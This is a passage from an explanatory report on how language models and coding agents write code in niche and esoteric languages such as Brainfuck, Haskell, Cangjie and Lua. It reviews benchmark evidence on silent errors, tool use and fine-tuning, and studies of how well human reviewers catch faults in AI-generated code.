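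In WhyML, the model could tell from error messages that something was wrong. In other languages, the same division sign can cause an error that produces no message. Dividing 7 by 2 gives 3.5 in Python, but the same expression runs in Java and gives 3, because Java drops the fraction when both numbers are integers.

### What the largest error count leaves out

The largest study doesn't establish what share of errors are silent, so it can't be used to estimate how many reach a reviewer. Nogueira and colleagues classified 86,726 failed programs that seven models wrote in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of these, 52,669 didn't compile and 34,057 failed while running. Even the larger models made simple mistakes such as forgetting to declare a variable or import a library. Rust had 23,416 compile failures, more than three times as many as Java, which the researchers attribute to Rust's stricter checks.

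The researchers deliberately left out programs that ran to the end and gave the wrong answer. An error message identifies the kind of failure, so a language model can sort tens of thousands of them. Classifying a wrong answer requires working out what the program was supposed to do, which the researchers considered too ambiguous at that scale. Their figures can therefore show which visible errors are common, but are not evidence that silent errors are rare. All four languages studied also have plentiful public code.

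### Lessons from esoteric languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) counts wrong answers in languages with hardly any public code. It tested five models on the same 80 problems in five esoteric languages, which people create as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. The best models solved every problem in Python or JavaScript, but without a coding agent's tools, no model solved more than about 11 percent in any of the esoteric languages. Agents have since done much better.

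In Unlambda, Whitespace and Shakespeare, which are supposed to be the rarer languages, between 70 and 100 percent of GPT-5.4's attempts failed before they could run. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15 to 20 percent did, while 35 to 60 percent ran and gave the wrong output. One explanation is that a model learns a language's grammar before it learns what the commands do, so a little familiarity would turn compile errors into logic errors.

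These results only weakly support that explanation. An earlier breakdown on the benchmark's project page matches them for Brainfuck, where 84 percent of errors were wrong outputs, and for Unlambda, where 75 percent were compile errors. It differs for the other two languages it gives figures for, since 93 percent of the errors in Befunge-98 and 59 percent of those in Shakespeare were runtime errors.

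The languages' order of rarity doesn't quite match model performance either. GitHub has 2,028 repositories tagged as Brainfuck, 125 as Whitespace, 86 as Befunge-98, 25 as Unlambda and 11 as Shakespeare. No model produced a valid Whitespace program, even though Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98.

The languages' grammars may explain the results better than their rarity does. A Brainfuck interpreter ignores any character that isn't one of the language's eight commands, and it rejects only unmatched brackets before running a program. Almost any text is therefore a valid program, so a model that writes nonsense will mostly produce logic errors. The benchmark's Whitespace interpreter, by contrast, rejects any visible character, including the explanations and formatting marks that the models kept adding to their answers.

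Tests in esoteric languages also can't show whether silent errors would mislead anyone. GPT-5.4 solved only 2.5 percent of the Brainfuck problems on its first try, so a user would quickly learn not to trust it. A better test would train copies of a model on different amounts of code in an invented language with an ordinary grammar.

Results from ordinary languages give some support to the idea that compile errors are the first to become less common. *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024) describes one model's results in COBOL as catastrophic. Its COBOL programs had many syntax errors, which were extremely rare in the other languages, and it did reasonably well in Julia. Giagnorio and colleagues' results are also consistent with this idea, since grammar errors dominated in Gleam and MoonBit but not in the low-resource languages.

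### What compilers miss

Haskell and OCaml are a harder test of whether compilers solve the problem, because their strict compilers check how a program uses every type of data. In *Perish or Flourish?*, Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026) built FPEval, a framework for testing models in these two languages and Scala, with Java for comparison. All but Java are functional languages, which encourage programmers to build programs from functions that don't alter existing data. FPEval's benchmark, FPBench, has 721 tasks from LeetCode, a programming practice website, with added tests for unusual inputs. The researchers ran GPT-5 with its reasoning switched off.

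GPT-5 passed all the tests on 42 percent of tasks in Haskell, 52 percent in OCaml, 58 percent in Scala and 61 percent in Java. The table covers only what happened after compilation. Its last two columns are calculations from the published results.

| Language | Programs that didn't compile (%) | Compiled programs that failed a test (%) | Compiled programs that failed a test or ran too long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
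| Haskell | 24 | 43 | 44 |
| OCaml | 14 | 39 | 40 |
| Scala | 9 | 36 | 36 |
| Java | 5 | 29 | 36 |

Haskell's compiler rejected almost a quarter of the programs, but 43 percent of those it accepted still failed a test, compared with 29 percent in Java. The study doesn't count crashes separately, so some of these failures may have been crashes, which a user would notice.

The last column, which counts programs that ran too long as failures, is more favourable to compilers. Many of the Java programs ran too long, so Java does no better than Scala. OCaml is only about four points worse, which could be due to chance. Haskell still has a gap of eight points, compared with 19 when programs that didn't compile are included. By this measure, compilers account for most of the difference. But a program that never finishes isn't a silent error, so the middle column is more relevant to a reviewer.

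The comparison is uncertain for two reasons. No Scala program ran too long, although Scala and Java run on the same platform, so the test setups may have treated slow programs differently. The Haskell programs that compiled may also come from easier tasks than those in the other languages, because difficult tasks probably caused more of the compile errors. If so, the table understates how much worse the model is at Haskell. The absolute figures are out of date, since newer models do better and people normally use them with reasoning switched on.

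### Is a little familiarity more dangerous?

If a model learns a programming language's grammar before the rest of the language, it might be most dangerous in languages it knows only partly, though this depends on how one measures danger.

The share of errors that are silent would be a misleading measure of risk, because it is also high in languages that models know well. *Large Language Models for Code Generation* summarises a study of seven models in which syntax errors made up less than 10 percent of all errors on three sets of Python problems. That doesn't make Python dangerous, because models make fewer errors in it overall than in unfamiliar languages.

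A better measure is how many programs a user receives per 100 requests that compile but are wrong. Lang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, on the same tasks, so we can compare two levels of ability. The table shows how many programs per 100 tasks compiled but failed a test.

| Model | OCaml | Haskell | Scala | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 50 | 65 | 57 |
| GPT-5 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 27 |

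GPT-3.5 passed the fewest tasks in OCaml, but it also produced the fewest wrong programs that compiled in that language, because the compiler rejected 43 percent of its OCaml programs. It passed more tasks in Scala but also produced more wrong programs that compiled. GPT-5 is better than GPT-3.5 in all four languages, and it produced the fewest wrong programs that compiled in Java.

Giagnorio and colleagues' retraining experiment shows the early part of this process. Before the extra training, most attempts at the hard Gleam problems broke the grammar, so fewer than half were grammatical but wrong. Afterwards, by a rough calculation, about 60% of the larger model's attempts were grammatical but wrong. Gleam's type checks would catch some of these. The two figures come from slightly different versions of the model.

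Together, these results suggest that silent errors become more common as a model begins to learn a language and rarer as it learns more, so the risk of them is higher when the model only partly knows the language. The evidence comes from two small sets of languages and from old models, and differences between compilers explain some of it. The languages with the most silent errors will also change. For example, a model that is past the peak in Scala may just be reaching it in Gleam.

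By another measure, the share of compiled programs that fail a test, more familiarity is always better. In OCaml, that share was 76 percent for GPT-3.5 and 39 percent for GPT-5. A program that compiles therefore deserves more trust if it comes from the stronger model, but users may trust it too much. It seems plausible that a user who gets wrong answers three times out of four will soon start checking everything, while one who gets a wrong answer one time in twenty may stop checking. But none of these studies observed users.

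### Working code in the wrong style

Carry-over also shows up in programs that work. Lang and colleagues searched the generated programs for imperative patterns, meaning step-by-step instructions that change stored values, which are normal in Java. They found them in 94 percent of GPT-5's Scala programs, 88 percent of its Haskell programs and 80 percent of its OCaml programs. GPT-4o's figures were 88, 63 and 42 percent, respectively.

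These percentages are probably too high, because the researchers searched for keywords and, in Haskell, counted features that experienced Haskell programmers also use, such as local definitions and heavy use of if-then-else. The Scala evidence is more convincing. The most frequent complaint about the Scala code, with 236 instances, was its use of "return", which Java programs need constantly but Scala style guides discourage.

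The team also ran standard style checkers on the programs that had passed every test. Only 45 percent of GPT-5's correct Haskell programs and 44 percent of its correct OCaml programs passed the style checks. The rate for Java was only slightly higher, at 51 percent, so poor style isn't limited to functional languages. GPT-5 had a lower pass rate than GPT-4o in all four languages, though the difference in Haskell was only one percentage point. Lang and colleagues suggest that models sacrifice style to pass tests. But GPT-5 also solved more tasks, and the additional ones may have needed messier programs.

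A Java programmer can follow Java-style Scala more easily than idiomatic Scala, which helps if nobody on the team knows Scala. But human readers are also prone to semantic carry-over, and code that looks like Java encourages them to assume that Java's rules apply. An experienced Scala programmer may overlook an unusual line, which is often a sign that something is wrong, because much of the program looks unusual.

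Some of the complaints concerned possible crashes rather than style. Haskell's compiler warned that certain functions didn't cover every possible input. If such a function receives an input it doesn't cover, the program crashes. By default, the compiler still lets the program run, so the fault can end up in deployed software if nobody reads or understands the warning.

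## Do tools and extra training close the gap?

Most of the wrong programs described so far came from models that wrote one answer and stopped. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. In June 2026, researchers reported that the best agents solved almost every problem in languages where models without tools failed badly. This is the strongest evidence that models' weakness in niche languages is temporary. Searching a manual or training on more code also helps, but each of these remedies needs something a niche language may lack.

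### Six agents in four esoteric languages

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on the 80 short problems from *EsoLang-Bench*, such as sorting a list or testing whether a number is prime. The agents had to solve them in Brainfuck, Whitespace, Shakespeare and Befunge-98. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can follow up, down, left or right.

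Each agent had a short guide to the language's main commands and some common mistakes, and could run programs without limit. It had three chances per problem to submit a program that passed six hidden tests. After a failed submission, the agent received the number of tests passed but not the tests themselves. It could keep its files and reuse code from one problem in the next.

The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved. The last column gives its score on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs in Python projects.

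| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | Python repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
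| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

Models without tools had solved at most about 11 percent of the problems in any of these languages, but GPT-5.4, working as an agent, solved 79 of the 80 in Brainfuck. Tools may not explain all of that difference, because the two studies tested different sets of models. The agents' results were stable, with each agent's score in each language varying by at most two problems across three runs.

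The agents' Python scores were almost no help in predicting how much they would differ on the esoteric problems. Kimi K2.5 came within three points of Opus 4.6 on the Python repairs but solved only about an eighth as many of the esoteric problems. The success of the best agents is therefore little guide to how a cheaper one will do in an unfamiliar language, even if the two seem equally capable in Python.

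### How the best agents did it

Brainfuck stores data in a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Its commands move along the row, add or subtract one, read or print a character, and repeat a step. It has no variables or functions, so the programmer has to remember what each cell contains and where the program is in the row. Even adding 200 and 100 is awkward, because the answer doesn't fit in one cell. The program has to store the digits separately and carry from one to the next, as in addition on paper.

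Opus 4.6 ran into this on the fourth problem, which asks for the sum of two integers. It first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code. This generator named the cells, tracked the current position, and had functions that produced the Brainfuck symbols for common steps, such as copying a number from one cell to another. The resulting Brainfuck program was 24,500 bytes long and passed all six tests. Opus 4.6 reused the Python functions on later problems.

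Sharma and colleagues tested how much the generators mattered by banning them. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 dropped from 64 problems solved to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The generators may not account for the whole drop, because the researchers enforced the ban by removing the command line, which may have taken away other useful abilities too. Generators written in languages other than Python also worked. Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems with generators in JavaScript and 55 with generators in Rust, while GPT-5.4 did about equally well in all three languages.

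Written advice to build a generator barely helped weaker agents. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 a small library of working generator functions, with no solutions to the problems, it solved 64. With the same library, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 rose only from 4 to 7. Haiku 4.5 also did barely better with unlimited test runs than with three per problem.

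A company could therefore help a mid-range agent by writing a good library for its in-house language once. The company would need to check that library very carefully, because a mistake in a shared function could end up in every program the agent generates.

### What the reviewer receives

Generators made the programs more reliable, but also longer and harder to read. The program that adds two integers is 24,500 bytes, which is 13 times as long as the failed attempt and would fill about eight printed pages. This comparison exaggerates the generator's effect, because a correct program written directly would probably also have been longer than the failed attempt. Still, even a Brainfuck enthusiast would struggle to find a mistake in a program that long, and the program for the next problem, multiplying two integers, was 27,631 bytes.

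The outcome in this example also depended heavily on the hidden tests. The agent had instructions to test every program before submitting it, so its own tests had presumably missed the fault in the short program. It switched to a generator only after its first answer failed the hidden tests, which someone else had written. A user without such tests could have received the short program, which ran but didn't always add correctly.

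Passing six tests also doesn't mean a program works for every input. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote its generator for the same sum in Rust and set aside nine cells for the digits of each number. It isn't clear what the program would do with a ten-digit number. A Rust programmer can see the limit in the generator and ask whether nine digits are enough, while someone reading the Brainfuck output would have to work it out from thousands of arrows and plus signs. This is one reason to consider reviewing the generator instead of its output.

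These problems would probably be milder in a language like Racket, which has variables and functions, so an agent has less reason to use a generator. The researchers limit their claim about generators to Brainfuck and Befunge-98, where writing code directly means tracking many small details by position.

### Feedback from a compiler

Real niche languages usually have a compiler or interpreter, and its error messages are the simplest help an agent can get. *Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (2025) compared four ways of helping models and found that tool calling, which lets a model use outside programs, worked better in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Such tools could therefore narrow the gap as well as raise scores in all languages.

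The clearest evidence of how compiler feedback affects the remaining errors comes from an experiment on C, a language with plentiful code. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) gave 699 tasks to 16 models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. If a program didn't compile, the model received the error message and tried again, up to five attempts in total. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters went from 18 to 97 percent, higher than any of the 16 models achieved without feedback.

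The researchers then checked by hand whether the programs did what the task asked. They did this for three tasks, with one program per model, which gave 48 programs with feedback and 48 without. The totals below are sums of their results.

| Result | Without compiler feedback | With compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 16 |
| Partly correct | 10 | 18 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 14 |

"Incorrect" covers programs that didn't compile, crashed or didn't attempt the task, and "partly correct" covers genuine attempts that lacked something crucial. Feedback reduced the number of incorrect programs by 12, but it added eight partly correct programs and only four correct ones.

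The sample is small, and the models are much weaker than current agents. The setup also stopped as soon as a program compiled, so a model had no reason to check its output. An agent that also runs tests should do better if the tests are good.

### Looking up the rules

An agent can learn from compiler messages that it has broken a rule, but not always what the rule is. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models the language's manual as well. They used Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in June 2024 and that has very little public code. Their system, ILA-agent, lets a model browse the manual's table of contents, search the manual by meaning, look up a data type, run small pieces of code and try its answer on a set of public tests. An answer counts as correct only if it passes separate private tests.

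The table shows the results on 155 problems, each requiring a short program written from an English description. The last two columns, calculated from the published percentages, show how many programs compiled but failed a private test.

| Model | Correct alone (%) | Correct with ILA-agent (%) | Compiled but failed, alone | Compiled but failed, with ILA-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 63 | 3 programs | 12 programs |
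| Qwen3-Max | 8 | 74 | 2 programs | 11 programs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 82 | 7 programs | 7 programs |

All three models improved greatly with ILA-agent. Cangjie programs that compiled were also wrong less often, at 5 to 11 percent compared with 9 to 38 percent without it. But DeepSeek and Qwen produced more wrong programs that compiled, because many more of their programs compiled. Claude's number didn't change. These counts are small and some of the failures may have been crashes, but they fit the earlier pattern in which a model that begins to learn a language makes fewer obvious errors and more hidden ones.

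ILA-agent can also repair logic errors. In another test, the researchers gave the models 32 Cangjie programs that compiled but each contained one bug. Claude fixed 21 without ILA-agent and 29 with it. Here, too, the agent could try its repairs on the public tests, so it could detect when a program ran but gave wrong results.

Running code helped Qwen3-Max about as much as searching did. It scored 74 percent on the first set of problems with every tool, and 54 percent when the researchers removed either search or the ability to run and test programs. The researchers note that the method relies on well-structured documentation and an environment where the agent can run code. They tested only one language, on short self-contained tasks.

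### Training on more code

Another approach is to train the model on the niche language, which can work even when the user's tools can't run code. In the experiment described earlier, training on a few million lines' worth of Gleam and MoonBit raised one model's score on hard problems from near zero to about 30 percent. *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages*, an earlier study by the same team (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025), shows that training can also make a model worse. The team trained five models on about 38,000 R functions and 40,000 Racket functions, most of which had been automatically translated from Python and tested.

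The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, improved from 7 to 18 percent in Racket. The largest, with 33 billion, fell from 33 to 28 percent in Racket and from 30 to 25 percent in R. The researchers suspect that there was too little data to adjust so many parameters usefully, so the training mainly damaged what the model had already learned. Putting a couple of worked examples in the prompt worked better for the largest model, raising its scores to 36 percent in Racket and 38 percent in R, still far below its 68 percent in Python.

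Examples in the prompt aren't reliable either. *EsoLang-Bench* found that they made no significant difference in esoteric languages, and that direct feedback from the interpreter worked better. This may be because examples help a model use rules it has already learned but are too few to teach it a new language. All the models in the 2025 study are now old, so the direction of its results matters more than the scores.

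Training has worked best for a narrower task, code completion, which suggests the next few words while a programmer types. In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, Kier, Zaitsev and colleagues (2026) built a completion tool for Pharo, a language with only about 2,000 public repositories. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 387,159 short pieces of Pharo code, then tested whether the models could fill in a hidden part of a correct program.

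| Test | 7-billion-parameter model before training (%) | After training (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problems, missing piece is a complete expression | 71 | 89 | 95 |
| Standard problems, missing piece starts anywhere in a statement | 45 | 53 | 52 |
| Practice exercises, missing piece is a complete expression | 69 | 86 | 92 |
| Practice exercises, missing piece starts anywhere in a statement | 36 | 43 | 41 |

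Claude was better at filling in complete expressions, but the small trained model roughly matched it when the gap could start anywhere, which is closer to how people use completion. The small model can run on a recent laptop, which suits firms with confidential code. But filling a gap in a correct program is much easier than writing the whole program. Completion also relies on a Pharo programmer to look at each suggestion as it appears, so it doesn't help an organisation without one.

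These results took considerable work. The team collected 748 repositories with a suitable licence and kept the 415 that loaded in a recent version of Pharo and used its standard file format. They wrote software to parse Pharo code and run the tests automatically, then translated 164 benchmark problems from Python and checked them by hand.

Where real code is scarce, a stronger model can write training examples for weaker ones. In *Synthetic Function Demonstrations Improve Generation in Low-Resource Programming Languages*, McKenna, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a large model write textbook-style examples from the documentation for Excel formulas, then trained smaller models on them. This worked better than letting the smaller models look up the documentation as they went. If the large model misread the documentation, its errors could pass to the smaller models.

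### Newer models and harder tests

Strong general models may now need neither tools nor extra training to write short programs in established niche languages. Thomas's *AoC 2025 LLM benchmark recap* describes a personal test on ten puzzle parts from Advent of Code, a yearly programming contest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each solved all ten on the first try in all twelve languages, including Racket, Haskell, OCaml and Elm. Earlier models had scored 37 to 45 points lower in Racket than in Python on matched problems.

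Ten successes in Racket are weak evidence about Racket alone, because a model that fails one puzzle in ten would still solve all ten about 35 percent of the time. But each model's 110 combined successes outside Python make it unlikely that the model fails more than about 3 percent of such puzzles. The puzzles seem to come from the first five days of the contest, which are usually easier, and perfect scores on them would hide any gap on harder work.

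MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI and the evaluator METR, sets much larger tasks. An agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code and match its output exactly on a set of tests, some of them hidden. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that models rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt one 16,000-line program in several languages, for between $100 and $400. But according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, the best overall score at the benchmark's launch was Opus 4.7's 56 percent, and every model failed on the most complex tasks.

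On the public leaderboard, agents generally have to write each program in both Go and Ada, an older language with far less public code. The main score combines the two, so it can't show whether agents do worse in Ada. The original program also provides an unusually good check, because it gives the right output for any input. A firm replacing an old system may have such a check, but one writing new software does not.

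Models released since June 2026 do well on project work in underrepresented languages, as *Longtail-SWE* showed, but they still fail many translation tasks. In a code migration test by the evaluation company Vals AI, models have to translate old COBOL programs into Java, and other programs between modern languages, without changing what the programs do. GPT-6 Astra scored 67.7 percent and Claude Opus 5 57.5 percent. These scores combine several kinds of translation, so they don't measure a weakness in COBOL specifically. But they are low enough that an organisation short of COBOL readers can't yet have a model translate everything into Java and trust the result.

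### What private languages lack

All the experiments with agents used languages that anyone can download and run. That isn't always true of a company's in-house language or the language of a particular industrial machine. The compiler may need a licence, work only through a graphical interface, or produce code that runs only on the machine. An agent that can't run its program doesn't get the error messages that led to most of the gains above, and letting it experiment on real equipment could be dangerous. A simulator can be used instead, but someone has to build it and check that it behaves like the machine.

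Documentation is likely to be a problem too. A short guide can cover all of Brainfuck, which has eight commands and no libraries, but an in-house language may have hundreds of functions, a manual that describes an older version, and conventions that only a few employees know. An agent that searches such a manual may follow an outdated rule and still write a program that compiles.

Training requires enough good code. The Pharo team had hundreds of repositories to choose from, while a company may have one large project full of old workarounds. The company would also need someone who knows the language to remove bad examples and judge the results, and many of these organisations have no such person.

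Tests are the hardest of these to replace. A compiler, a manual and more training all make a program more likely to run, but they contain no information about the dose a particular hospital wants to calculate or the pressure at which a particular valve should open. Researchers supplied the correct answers in the experiments, but in practice someone who knows what the program is for has to supply them. That person doesn't necessarily have to read the language.

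## Can human reviewers catch errors in a language few of them read?

Someone who knows the correct dose can find a silent error by running the program and checking the result, but a code reviewer has to find it by reading. Reviewers miss many faults even in languages they know well. Researchers don't seem to have measured how much worse reviewers do in a language they don't know, so the evidence on this is indirect.

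### Reviewing code in a familiar language

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in twelve short programs, half of them in Python and half in Java. They avoided very obvious faults, such as bugs that crash the program. They then recruited 29 developers, who each reviewed programs in a language they knew. In the median review without AI help, the developer found half of the planted faults. The developers spent at least half an hour on a review on average, so they weren't skimming.

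About 70 percent of these faults concerned things like duplicated code or inaccurate documentation, so the result is only a rough guide to how often reviewers notice wrong answers. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly, with 86 Python programmers. Each was shown short functions with an assertion, a line of code stating something that must be true of the function's result. Language models had written the assertions, and half were wrong.

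The programmers judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Their approval was therefore weak evidence that an assertion was correct. If one assertion in ten is wrong, approval by a programmer with these accuracy rates lowers the chance of error only from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

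One of the functions returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1]. The incorrect assertion kept the repeats from the first list, so it expected [1, 1] and would have rejected the right answer. When ten other developers did similar tasks while thinking aloud, they often compared each part of the assertion with the function's written description. This can reveal a missing requirement, but it's a poor way to notice code that resembles the description yet behaves differently.

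Adding an explanation in plain English didn't improve accuracy overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than good ones, and they made programmers more confident than no explanation did. This matters for niche languages, because a person who can't read Racket will probably rely on the model's explanation of its Racket code.

The online survey used short functions, and a reviewer who knows the project may do better. But the participants knew the language and had only one line to judge, advantages that a reviewer of niche code may lack.

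### The missing experiment

Both experiments used people who knew the language, which is normal in this field. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022), a review of research on how people understand code, found that some researchers chose a popular language because their participants knew it. Java was the most common choice, followed by C, C++ and Pascal. Using a familiar language makes it easier to recruit people and isolate other influences, but these experiments don't measure the effect of knowing the language.

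A suitable experiment would compare fluent Lua programmers with Python programmers who have never used Lua. Both groups would review the same Lua programs. Some programs would contain ordinary logic errors, such as adding a discount instead of subtracting it. Others would contain semantic carry-over errors, where the code would be right in Python but is wrong in Lua. The rest would be correct, so the researchers could also count false alarms.

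If general programming skill is enough, the Python programmers should find nearly as many errors of both kinds as the Lua programmers. If carry-over affects readers as it affects models, the Python programmers should do reasonably well on the ordinary errors and badly on the others. The experiment wouldn't need to be large. Showing that detection falls from 50 to 35 percent would take about 170 judgements from each group, or somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to be similar. For comparison, Kaufman and colleagues collected about 860 judgements.

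### Reading Lua by Python's rules

There is some evidence that people carry rules over from one language to another. *It's Like Python But* (2018) describes a tool that teaches R to Python programmers. The tool points out which Python rules also work in R and which parts of R are new. It also warns about "gotchas", where something familiar from Python doesn't work in R or means something else. This problem, which the researchers call negative transfer, is the human version of semantic carry-over.

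Experience can make some misreadings of code more likely. Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, asked programmers to predict the exact output of ten small Python programs. More experienced programmers usually did better, but experience could hurt when a program broke their assumptions about how related lines of code would behave. The study is old and covers only one language, but it suggests that experienced readers partly see what they expect to see.

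Suppose an online shop should sell an item only if it is in stock. A Python programmer can check the number left with "if stock", because Python treats zero as false. Lua treats zero as true, so the same condition in Lua lets customers buy an item that has run out. A model that follows Python's rule could write this line, and a reviewer who assumes the same rule would approve it, however carefully they read it.

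The same habit can also cause false alarms. Suppose a Lua program should record a temperature whenever a sensor sends one. The condition "if temperature" is correct here, because it is false only when the reading is missing. A Python programmer would think the program ignores readings of zero degrees and might ask for an unnecessary change.

It's therefore plausible that a Python-trained reviewer will sometimes misread code in the same way the model miswrote it, but nobody has shown how often this happens. Whether they make the same mistake depends on which languages their habits come from. Java doesn't accept a number as a condition, so a Java programmer might find "if stock" strange and look up the rule. If nobody on a team knows Lua, a reviewer with a non-Python background may be more useful than another Python programmer. Any reviewer could also find the error without knowing Lua's rule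 by setting the stock to zero and running the program.

### Does unfamiliar code make reviewers more careful?

A reviewer who knows that they don't understand a language might slow down, ask questions or refuse to approve the change. Survey evidence gives this some support. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners how they review pull requests from people and from AI. About 65 percent initially trusted AI pull requests less. If doubts remained after review, 44 percent would block an AI's pull request, compared with 19 percent for a person's.

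However, the methods these reviewers said they use to resolve doubts depend on knowing the language. Fifty-five percent would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for an AI's pull request, compared with 29 percent for a person's. They were also more likely to check an AI's code by rewriting part of it themselves. A Python programmer who works through the empty-stock case in Lua will confidently reach the wrong conclusion. The survey may exaggerate how differently people treat AI's code, because respondents saw the question about people first and the matching question about AI on the same page.

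In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants had to accept or reject a proposed revision to some code. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The researchers had expected this because people under mental strain may rely more on the suggestions they are given. An unfamiliar language probably adds to that strain, which would also make reviewers more likely to accept incorrect code. This is an inference, since the experiment did not vary participants' knowledge of the language.

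Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code doesn't reliably help. In the same experiment, labelling the revision as human or AI had no clear effect on their decisions. Two older and smaller studies did find effects. Rahman and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), participants who knew that a language model had written the code searched it more thoroughly and were better at checking and repairing it. The tasks may explain the difference, because repairing a program requires more engagement with the code than accepting a suggestion does. Even if a label makes reviewers more suspicious of "if stock", they still need to know that Lua treats zero as true.

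Any extra caution may also wear off. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30 to 37 percent between the first and second half of each person's reviews. Comments per review fell by 22 percent between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

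Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers approved more of the agents' work out of habit, but they couldn't measure the quality of the code. If the agents had improved, approving more would be reasonable. Reviewers can't easily tell whether their trust is justified, because they may never find out that they approved a silent error. Someone who can't read the language is even less likely to notice misplaced trust.

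### How much code people merge without reading

In public projects, people now seem to review agents' code about as often as other people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14 percent, the usual figure for people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues also included unmerged pull requests. Calculated from their totals for projects with pull requests from both agents and people, about 30 percent of agents' pull requests and 31 percent of people's had a human reviewer.

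In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the developer who had run the agent was the only person to examine 40 percent of agents' pull requests, compared with an equivalent figure of 21.5 percent for people's. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. Duma and colleagues found that 26 percent of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2 percent on people's. Many of the remaining comments were only thanks or approval.

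Inside companies, the amount of code may matter more to review than who or what wrote it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that told its developers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it attributed about 90 percent of them to AI in its own labels. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The table converts these shares into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests.

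| Pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but not enough to keep up with the growing amount of it. The number of pull requests with a written comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. AI reviewers covered 84 percent of pull requests by the end.

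The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat. This could mean that the missing human reviews would have caught little, or that the AI reviewers made up for them. These figures are weaker evidence about silent errors, because a company only reverses a change after someone has noticed a problem.

Some people who can read the code are choosing not to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that human review comments per line of code had declined in leading open-source AI projects. It also quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." But only 26 percent of the software professionals surveyed in *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025) said they would be comfortable putting generated code into use without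 human review.

### How much difference a missing reader makes

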